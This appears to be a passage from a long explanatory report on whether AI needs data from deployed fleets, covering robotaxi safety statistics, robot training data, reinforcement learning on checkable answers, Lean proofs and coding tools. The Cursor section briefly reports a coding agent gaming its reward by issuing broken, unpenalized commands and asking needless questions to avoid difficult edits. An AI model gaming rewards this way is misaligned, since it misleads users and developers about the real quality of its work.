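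The same data make it very unlikely that Waymo's cars are much deadlier than human drivers on these streets. With two fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, and with three it is 2.9. To show that its rate is below RAND's 1.09, a company with two fatal crashes would need about 580 million miles, or 6.3/r instead of the 3/r needed with none.

A calculation that Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, gave Zipper in January shows how easily such small numbers mislead. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, which looked worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. By June the same calculation gave one per 136 million miles with two crashes, or one per 90 million with three, and Waymo looked better than average. Raifman also compared a count of vehicles in fatal crashes for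 Waymo with a count of deaths for the country, which makes any robotaxi company look worse than it is.

A widely covered New York report claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes replied that a single incident accounted for a third of Waymo's rate. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.

Serious injuries and deaths taken together are a firmer basis for judging safety. There were three such crashes, against an expected 58. Even if the benchmark were five times too high, the expected number would be about 12, and the chance of three or fewer would be only about 0.3%.

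Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths alone will take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the present mileage is too low. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 2 billion in about eight years.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's safety claims rest mainly on supervised driving. In November 2025 the company said that cars using Full Self-Driving went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver.

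These figures measure the software and the driver supervising it together. If drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes the software would have, the software alone would crash every 500,000 miles, which is worse than average. It would match the average if drivers prevented about six in seven. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes its drivers prevent, and a list of takeovers wouldn't be enough to work it out, because many takeovers don't prevent a crash.

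The choice of roads probably also makes Tesla's safety record look better. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and owners decide where to switch the system on. Teslas are also newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking. Supervision can also make the software look less safe, since IIHS warns that people who have to watch a machine drive get tired and trust it too much. So billions of supervised miles can be excellent training data without showing how often the car would crash unsupervised.

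The driverless service should provide better evidence, but Tesla has published little that outsiders can use. Understanding AI reports that its robotaxis had two crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Tesla blacks out nearly everything important in its reports to NHTSA, including the account of what happened. The institute's method depends on reading those accounts, so it can't be applied to Tesla's reports.

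By July 2026 Tesla had driven 380,000 driverless miles. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had about 1.2 injury crashes in that distance. An average driver would have had a 29% chance of having none, so a clean record would have been weak evidence of safety. At 10 million miles, the total that Tesla announced in December, the benchmark predicts more than 30 injury crashes. If those miles were all driverless, Tesla now has enough data to show whether its taxis injure people less often than human drivers do. For others to check this, Tesla would have to publish where it drove those miles and what happened in each crash. It has driven less than 4% of the 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths.

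NHTSA has at least two open inquiries into the robotaxis. It opened the first on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin. This inquiry concerns the vehicle itself rather than how well it drives. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, some of which assume a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. The Cybercab has none of these. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the data behind Tesla's certification and how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

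The other inquiry does concern driving. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones when children are present. The petitioner sent links to three videos, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. In October NHTSA began to assess whether the claim justifies a full investigation.

### Before the miles exist

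A company has no driverless miles to count when it decides to remove the driver. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods. The industry uses the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear power and railways.

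A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that somebody can test. Part of a case for a robotaxi might go like this:

1. **Claim.** The car does not endanger children getting on or off a school bus.
2. **Argument.** This holds if the car detects the bus's signals, stays still while they are on, gets correct answers when it asks for help, and the company notices if any of this fails.
3. **Evidence.** For detection, the company measures how often the software misses the signals in recordings it has not trained on. For staying still, it runs the new release in a simulator with buses in many positions. For remote help, it tests its staff with real images and counts wrong answers. For monitoring, it checks how long earlier violations went unnoticed.

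The list does not include training data. A larger training set may reduce the number of missed signals, but the evidence is the measured number of misses. A safety case can also fail because it omits a hazard. If the engineers had not considered that remote staff might give wrong answers, they would have missed the cause of the violation in Austin in January 2026.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, the main standard for such cases, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists hazards and topics that a case must address or justify omitting, and it requires an assessor independent of the development team. It does not set a crash rate or a number of test miles. Companies must keep comparing the case with what happens on the road and revise it when an assumption proves wrong. This partly solves the problem of updates, because the company must check which parts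 of the argument still hold after a new release.

Waymo states its top-level goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk". It divides up the possible hazards, sets criteria for each, and tests every new combination of software and hardware against those criteria before release. Waymo has published the criteria, but it also chose them, and outsiders can't rerun the tests because the simulator belongs to Waymo. The German certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. Such an audit checks procedures and does not measure how often a remote worker gives the wrong answer.

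Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from scenario tests, which put the software in dangerous situations in simulation or on a closed track. Waymo compares its cars in such conflicts with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when put in the place of the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when put in the place of the other driver.

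Tests like these can give evidence about fatal situations without anyone getting hurt, but they are based on human drivers' crashes, and software also fails in ways people don't. Liu estimates that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of self-driving cars happen in situations that are routine for a human driver. A collection of human crashes would contain few of these situations, so a car that passed every test could still make other mistakes, such as driving into a flood.

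Companies therefore also remove the safety driver in stages. At first a trained person sits at the wheel, and whenever that person takes over, engineers work out what the car would have done otherwise. Next, the company may run a few driverless cars in a small area for its own employees, then admit the public and widen the area.

The stages limit the harm from a bad decision, but each one can detect only large faults. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.4 injury crashes in 100,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would have about four, and the company would stop. A car twice as dangerous would have a 47% chance of no injury crashes, so it might well go on to the next stage.

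Kalra and Paddock wanted regulators to treat early services as pilot studies and to change the rules as the results came in. How quickly a company moves from one stage to the next is also a commercial decision. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, warned that the danger would be Alphabet pushing Waymo to expand too fast, and cited Cruise as an example. A bigger fleet would reach 2 billion miles sooner, but it would also drive more miles with a faulty software release before anyone noticed the fault.

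## Robots: whether the fleet approach carries over

Waymo could remove its safety drivers in stages because its cars already drove well enough to be worth supervising. Most companies that build general-purpose robots still need a machine that can handle unfamiliar objects, and many are setting up fleets with human operators to record the data they lack.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial for *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of data.

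A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 131 million words a year, so 100,000 years of reading comes to about 13 trillion words. The estimate is rough. The editorial applies it to text and images, but in an interview the following week, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg gave the same 100,000 years for text alone.

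Goldberg argues that a robot needs video paired with the commands sent to its motors to learn movements. People produce these pairs by teleoperation. A worker steers a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer logs the position of every joint, so eight hours of work produces eight hours of data.

Goldberg considered two easier sources of training data, simulation and online video, and found both unreliable for manual tasks. Simulation works well enough for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but gripping depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including plenty of people cooking and folding laundry, but nobody can yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional footage.

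The 100,000-year figure doesn't account for the difference between reading and moving. A robot may not need as many years of movement data as a language model needs of reading. Goldberg suspects that robots need more, because their task is harder. But they could need less if they can use what a vision-language model has already learned from text and images.

His projection that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away also assumed that data collection would stay at its 2025 pace, which it didn't. Less than three months after the editorial, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years, with another 10,000 hours added every week. At that rate, the company would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. If the rate doubled every year, it would need less than twelve years. By Elluswamy's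 figure of 500 years of driving a day, Tesla's customer fleet covers 100,000 years in less than seven months.

Goldberg thinks robotics can go ahead without waiting. He proposes using conventional engineering alongside machine learning to build robots that do one paid job, and collecting data while they work. Conventional engineering here means separate modules that engineers can test one by one, with algorithms based on geometry and physics. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that makes package-sorting machines.

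Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about one package every seven seconds. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. At that speed, three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%, or one failure in about 170 packages. Ambi could sell its robots long before they were perfect because a dropped package costs a warehouse very little, whereas a taxi that mishandled one junction in 170 could not carry passengers.

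Goldberg expects such robots to move on to related skills, just as Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them. His case depends heavily on how much the sorting data helped with stacking, which he doesn't report.

### The debate on data and models

*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which the journal published on the same day as the editorial, presents a debate on whether its title is true. Goldberg had moderated a live version in Atlanta that May. MIT CSAIL, where three of the six speakers work, describes the live debate in *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

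Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for relying on data. Rus argued that physics provides clean models of controlled settings, but that their assumptions fail outside those settings. She also argued that nobody can derive a method for folding laundry from first principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

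On the other side, Aude Billard said that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Frank Park argued that principles of motion and force contain knowledge that data alone can't fully capture, and can guide which data to collect. Leslie Kaelbling was concerned about safety, and said that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg wanted a hybrid approach, and gave examples of robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physical model could have predicted.

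Billard's objection could weaken as companies collect more data, but Kaelbling's would stand however much they had, because a long run of successes doesn't explain when a network will fail. Neither side's position settles whether robotics needs fleets. A researcher can believe that data will solve robotics and still have no use for a fleet of robots. Rus, for example, gets her data from volunteers who wear sensors while they chop vegetables and pour liquids in a laboratory kitchen.

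### What made driving data cheap

Recorded driving was cheap to collect for reasons that have little to do with AI. People already drove cars, using the same controls the software would use. Cars were also worth buying before they could drive themselves, so Tesla's customers pay for the cameras and the electricity, and they drive unpaid. Driving is also a single task, done with one kind of machine that has very few controls.

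| | Warehouse arms | Factory humanoids | Home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people already do the task in a machine that records it? | No, they sort by hand | No | No |
| Is the robot useful before it is autonomous? | Partly, if staff deal with its failures | Hardly, since a remote operator saves no labour | Partly, if remote operators finish the chores |
| Is there one body, one task and few controls? | Nearly | One body per maker, but many tasks and dozens of joints | No |

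Warehouse arms are the robots most like self-driving cars, and the engineering that Goldberg recommends makes them useful early. But their work is repetitive, so the data they record has little variety. Thousands of industrial robots already run around the clock, and Goldberg notes that companies save little of the data, partly because most of these robots repeat the same weld or coat of paint.

A humanoid in a factory has far more to control than a car does. One hand of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid can move in 22 independent ways. Differences between robot bodies may be starting to matter less, though. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. If so, companies could pool recordings from different robots more easily than Cruise could combine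 its driving data with Waymo's.

Home robots meet the fewest of the conditions but would collect the most varied data. 1X and Weave Robotics can have a remote operator take over when a robot in someone's home can't do a chore. The recordings are valuable because, as in DAgger, they show how a person responds to a situation the software got into. But somebody has to pay the operator. To match the 500 years of driving that Tesla's customers do each day, a company would need about 550,000 people teleoperating robots eight hours a day, seven days a week.

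### Narrow jobs and new situations

Goldberg's plan depends on robots encountering things they can learn from while they work. Paxton (2026), a robotics researcher, argues in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* that this seldom happens. Useful work generally requires a success rate of 97% to 99.9% or more, and the easiest way to reach it is to narrow the job until the robot has trained on nearly everything it will meet. Its recordings then look much like the ones its developers already had and add little that would help with another job. As the robot improves, it also produces fewer failures to learn from.

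Xiaomi's robot for fitting self-tapping nuts improved quickly by the standards of driving, though Paxton uses it as an example of how slowly robots improve. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, which cut failures by a factor of almost five. At that pace, each extra nine of reliability takes about six months, compared with the roughly two years Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

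To show how much a general-purpose robot might have to experience, Paxton counts the numbers that describe a robot with two arms on a moving base:

- 3 for the position and heading of the base
- 1 for the height of the torso
- 12 for the hands, each with three for position and three for orientation
- 2 for how far the grippers are open

That makes 18. Each object in the scene adds another 6, for its own position and orientation. If every number can take ten values, a scene with N objects has this many possible states:

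10^(18 + 6N)

One object gives 10²⁴ states, five give 10⁴⁸, and ten give 10⁷⁸, which approaches the number of atoms in the known universe. Even with one object, a million robots each recording ten different states a second would need about three billion years to cover them all.

Paxton concedes that the useful part of this space is fairly small, which makes the count a much weaker argument. The same method makes driving look equally hopeless. Suppose five numbers describe a car (two for its position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle) and four describe every other road user. If each number can take ten values, a street with 20 other road users has 10⁸⁵ possible states. Yet Waymo's cars drive through busy cities after a few hundred million miles.

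The number of states would be a fair guide to how much practice a robot needs only if it had to learn each state separately. A robot learning to pick up a mug mostly needs to know where its hand is relative to the mug, which takes six numbers wherever the mug stands. At ten values each, that is a million states instead of 10²⁴. A network also fills in the gaps between examples, so a grip that works with the mug turned by 10 degrees and by 20 degrees will probably work at 15. The robot mostly just has to avoid the objects it isn't touching. If it handles ten objects one after another, it may therefore need about ten times as much practice as for one, but not 10⁵⁴ times as much.

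In another respect, the count is too low. Ten positions across a table one metre wide are about 10 centimetres apart, which is too coarse for fitting a key into a lock. The count also leaves out weight, softness and friction, which Goldberg considers the hard part. Only experiments can show how much data a robot needs.

Paxton's point about narrow jobs is a serious problem for Goldberg's plan, regardless of the count. Ambi's machines fail often enough to provide useful data. A machine that never stops and drops three packages an hour would produce about 26,000 examples of drops a year, but none of them would contain data about buttoning a shirt. For very narrow factory jobs, such as inserting a plug, Paxton thinks developers can collect all the data they need before the robot starts work, so there is no flywheel.

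He makes an exception for self-driving because driving is valuable enough to justify collecting endless data on one task. That makes it a poor precedent for general-purpose robots, which are supposed to be valuable because they can do many tasks. He also makes an exception for homes, where robots constantly encounter something new. Elsewhere, he thinks companies need staff who keep inventing tasks for robots to practise. He expects the problem to go away eventually, as the number of robots grows and companies share the data they record.

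### Recording people instead of robots

Generalist collects varied data without waiting for robots that can do varied work. People wear inexpensive devices that record them handling objects, and the company trains its models on the recordings. These come from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and show activities from peeling potatoes to threading bolts.

With GEN-0, in November 2025, Generalist measured how much such data helps. It trained models on different amounts of it, gave each some further training on 16 sets of tasks, and tested how well they predicted the next movement in recordings they had not seen. The error followed

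L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements in the initial training, or pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. Unlike the driving formula, this one has no floor, so it predicts that the error keeps falling towards zero. That can't hold for ever, because two people may fold the same shirt in different ways.

Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. This fits Waymo's finding that networks have to grow along with their training sets. In Generalist's blind comparisons of the models on real robots, more pretraining also led to more successes, so the gains weren't limited to predictions. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, also required more than 550 hours of data on the tasks themselves.

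Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reduced that to about one hour of robot data per task. By then the collection had reached half a million hours. The company published success rates on three tasks for GEN-1, GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
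| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The improvement from the first column of results to the second is among the best evidence in robotics that data matters, because the two models differ mainly in whether they were trained on the recordings. The further rise to 99% is weaker evidence about data, since Generalist also used more computing power, reinforcement learning and new techniques for running the model. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. By the arithmetic RAND used for cars, packing 100 phones in a row without a failure shows only with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99% and that others would need even higher rates to be useful.

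None of the pretraining data came from robots, so the results support the claim that robotics was short of data but undermine the claim that it needs fleets of robots to collect it. The wearable devices give manual work what driving always had, a machine that records the person doing it. But the recordings aren't a free by-product of the work, because Generalist has to design the devices, send them out and find people to wear them, partly through outside firms.

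The company also reports that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. It compared models pretrained on eight data collections, and their prediction errors on dexterous tasks differed by less than 5%. It is hard to judge what that comparison shows about volume without knowing the size of each collection.

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, has had success with teleoperation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who devised a set of difficult household challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after people demonstrated each task hundreds of times. This result counts against the view Tedrake took in the debate, that robots will need to sense force and touch. It doesn't show how success rises with the number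 of demonstrations, so it can't replace a scaling study.

### Borrowing knowledge instead of collecting it

Starting with a model that already contains broad knowledge of the world can also reduce the number of recordings needed. In November 2026, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model that converts images and instructions into movements. The company tested it in Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robots had to pick loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them in the right containers. A separate reasoning model tracked the work, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

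A success rate of 96% is just below the range that Paxton considers necessary for useful work, and the job is as narrow as one would expect from his argument. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google hasn't disclosed how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the line was running.

The training is more relevant than the score to the comparison with cars. According to Gasgoo, Google used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse failures. This replaces some of the recording and engineering work that a system like Tesla's data engine requires, but Google still lists the need for substantial physical data among the difficulties of robotics, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

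Robots with these models still have uneven skills. In his September 2025 interview, Goldberg said no robot could change a light bulb. Ten months later, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

General language models are a cleaner test of whether skills learned from other data carry over to robots, because their developers built them for text, images and code. In July 2026 the results were poor. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave several models control of simulated robots. Models that had to direct an arm's movements themselves completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up, even though the simulator paused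 while the model worked out each command. Without the pause, a legged robot would need about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce less than one.

The models did much better when they supervised a network that specialists had trained to move the robot. Their supervision made results slightly worse on tasks the network could already do, but the strongest models helped with tasks it couldn't do alone.

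Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. It produced a striking likeness after five attempts. More systematic tests followed on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots, with 30 trials of each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of the trials, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts.

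Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) limited how much the models could learn from experience. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. Physical Intelligence uses hundreds of demonstrations for a task, so a model that succeeds after five practice runs must rely mainly on its earlier training. Artificial Analysis also runs a test with physical robot arms, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It is already adding harder tasks.

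The timing of recent progress also supports borrowing from general language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control models on a range of tests. In the year to August 2026, while robotics companies were rapidly collecting data, Playground measured no progress on tasks that require precision. In the next three months, the leading model's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold, and general language models took the top two places overall. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in these rankings, but the improvement on Ember-0 supports the same conclusion.

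It is uncertain how much of this skill the models transferred from other training data. OpenAI employs roboticists and may have trained Astra on robot recordings, which somebody would have had to collect. Some skills also seem easier to transfer than others. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* covers a simulated contest in which four general models beat specialised robot networks at following instructions and spatial judgement. All four lost to the best specialised network at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles, after which it lifted the pot without trouble.

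That failure came from missing knowledge that one sentence could supply, but a robot can't learn from a sentence how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato. Balance is also hard to put into words, but according to Goldberg, robots can practise it in simulation. So delicate contact with objects is the skill for which robots most need recordings of real handling, though the results with T-shirts suggest that this need is shrinking.

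Language models are also slow and expensive for robot work. Playground estimates that, if the recent pace of progress holds, the best system could within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. A warehouse that sorts a package every seven seconds can't use such a system. It needs a small, fast network, which has to learn from examples.

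Berman and colleagues suggest that the language models may already be good enough to produce those training examples for robots. A slow model could work through a task many times, and a fast network could then train on the successful attempts, much as Waymo trains small networks to copy big ones. This would provide data without people steering the robots by hand or customers owning them. But the robots would still have to make those attempts with real objects wherever a simulator gets the contact wrong, and at a success rate of 41%, more than half of those attempts would fail.

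## Language, mathematics and software agents: progress without a fleet

The language models that now control robot arms got most of their abilities from text that people had written for other purposes, long before there were AI products to collect data. A language model trains by predicting each word from the words before it, so a page of text provides several hundred training examples, each with its correct answer. Recorded driving also pairs situations with responses, but someone first had to put cars with cameras on the road to record it.

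Text, like recordings of careful drivers, contains few examples of people making mistakes, detecting them and recovering, because people mostly publish finished work. A journal prints the proof that worked and leaves out the approaches that failed, and a program in a public archive doesn't show the debugging behind it. This gap began to matter once developers wanted models to solve hard problems as well as write fluently, since a model that works alone for hours needs such examples.

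Developers can pay people to write out their working or to grade a model's answers. But experts are slow and expensive, and nobody can supply the answer to an unsolved problem.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers got round much of this shortage by having models write their own worked examples and using a program to mark them. The examples answered questions such as "How many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 7 but not by 11?"

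1. The model writes 16 solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one, 130, and ignores the working.
3. Suppose four solutions are right. The average mark is then 0.25. Training makes each right solution more probable, in proportion to its lead of 0.75 over the average, and each wrong one less probable, in proportion to its shortfall of 0.25.
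4. The adjusted model goes on to the next question.

People write none of the 16 solutions. They supply only the question and its answer, and software can generate many of those too. In programming, tests replace the stored answer.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a question 2% of the time gets at least one right in only 28% of batches of 16, and a model that never solves it gets no signal however long it tries. Training on human text brings a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. The signal also carries little detail, since one mark may have to cover thousands of words of working, and a solution that reaches 130 by faulty reasoning gets full marks.

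So the scarce inputs became computing power and problems whose solutions can be reliably checked. Software, mathematics contests and science questions, the fields in which METR measured the fastest progress, have plenty of such problems.

### Why a proof checker changes the problem

A program can check a proof line by line if the proof is detailed enough, even though there is no final answer to compare with a stored one. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

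Suppose an AI agent is trying to prove a theorem that someone has already stated in Lean. On line 40 of a candidate proof, the agent assumes that a quantity is positive without having shown it, so the checker rejects the proof and reports the line. The mistake has wasted only a few seconds of computing, and nobody has relied on it. The agent can repair the line or drop the approach. Once the checker accepts a complete version, the theorem is proved, even if thousands of earlier versions failed.

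If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a proof has a probability p of success, a prover needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one proof. This is the RAND formula for cars, with the success rate in place of the death rate. For a driverless taxi service, what matters is the chance that all n trips succeed, which is pⁿ if each trip has a probability p of success. A prover that makes 10,000 attempts needs to succeed 0.03% of the time for a 95% chance of a proof, while a taxi service needs to succeed 99.9995% of the time for the same chance of completing 10,000 trips without a failure.

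Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to miss the same idea, and if the model has no chance of solving a problem, more attempts don't help. But a success rate that would make a taxi useless has turned out to be enough for a great deal of mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

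About 45% of those papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a human reader can easily miss but a proof checker catches easily.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Either way, no company had recorded thousands of mathematicians at work to make the result possible. The models could learn from the published literature and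 get feedback from the proof checker.

A checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If somebody translated the theorem wrongly, the agent may have proved something else, so a person still has to read the statement, though this is far less work than reading the proof.

Driving can use only part of this approach. A car can fail in a simulator without harming anyone, but no program can certify that its plan is safe when that depends on what a pedestrian does next. The car also has to act on some plan immediately.

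### Coding tools and their users

Software is partly like mathematics, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. But only the programmer can say whether a suggestion is the one they wanted. Coding tools are therefore the closest thing in AI to Tesla's fleet. Programmers already worked at computers that could record what they did, and a coding tool is useful even if it is often wrong.

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit and lets them accept it with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains the Tab model on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day in total.

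Cursor's difficulty was that unwanted suggestions distract people. GitHub's rival tool, Copilot, had dealt with this by adding a second, small model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. It blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the rewards of the main model. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

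0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The model gets the highest total reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, though nobody programs that rule into it.

The calculation that turns rewards into adjustments is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each adjustment Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect new data. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

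| | Tesla's 2021 data engine | Cursor Tab |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does while it collects data | Runs in shadow mode without steering | Makes suggestions that users see |
| Source of the right answer | Later frames, slower networks and human reviewers | The user accepts or rejects |
| Time per round | About two and a half weeks | Under two hours |
| Cost of a mistake during collection | None, because a person is driving | A moment's distraction |

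Like DAgger, and unlike shadow mode, Cursor's method collects responses to what the model actually did. But a rejection is less informative than a correction, because it doesn't show what the user wanted.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The model mostly learned from the data when not to make a suggestion. Fewer unwanted suggestions make it easier for users to concentrate, but they aren't evidence that the model writes better code.

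Later results have been smaller. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and ships a new version every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work, by issuing broken commands that weren't penalized and by asking needless questions to put off difficult edits. Cursor uses this data to supplement training in simulated environments, and it had a working agent before it began training on user reactions.

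GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports gains of a similar size after work that combined new models with developer feedback. The acceptance rate rose by 12%, and users accepted and kept 20% more characters. For a related feature, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month. It tests them on fixed cases, then with its own and Microsoft's engineers, and finally on a small share of live requests.

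These are much like the stages by which a robotaxi company removes its safety driver, but the last one is far more informative. To detect a rise in acceptance from 30% to 30.3%, a company needs around 370,000 suggestions from each model, if it treats them as independent. A popular tool can collect that many quickly, whereas RAND estimated that detecting a 20% fall in reported crashes would take 65 million miles of driving. But acceptance is a weak measure of quality, because a user can accept code with a security hole and never find out.

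### Medical diagnosis

Medicine has enormous archives of patient records. A record typically contains symptoms, tests, results and a diagnosis, but it often omits the questions the doctor asked, what the doctor noticed as the patient walked in, and the illnesses considered and dropped. If the patient never came back, it may not show whether the diagnosis was right. A model that copied such records would learn what doctors wrote, including their mistakes, but not much about how to choose the next question.

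Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several language models as a panel of simulated clinicians, which ask questions, order virtual tests and revise their ideas, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the physicians' rate. The test used 304 cases, according to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*, and the physicians had to work alone without reference books.

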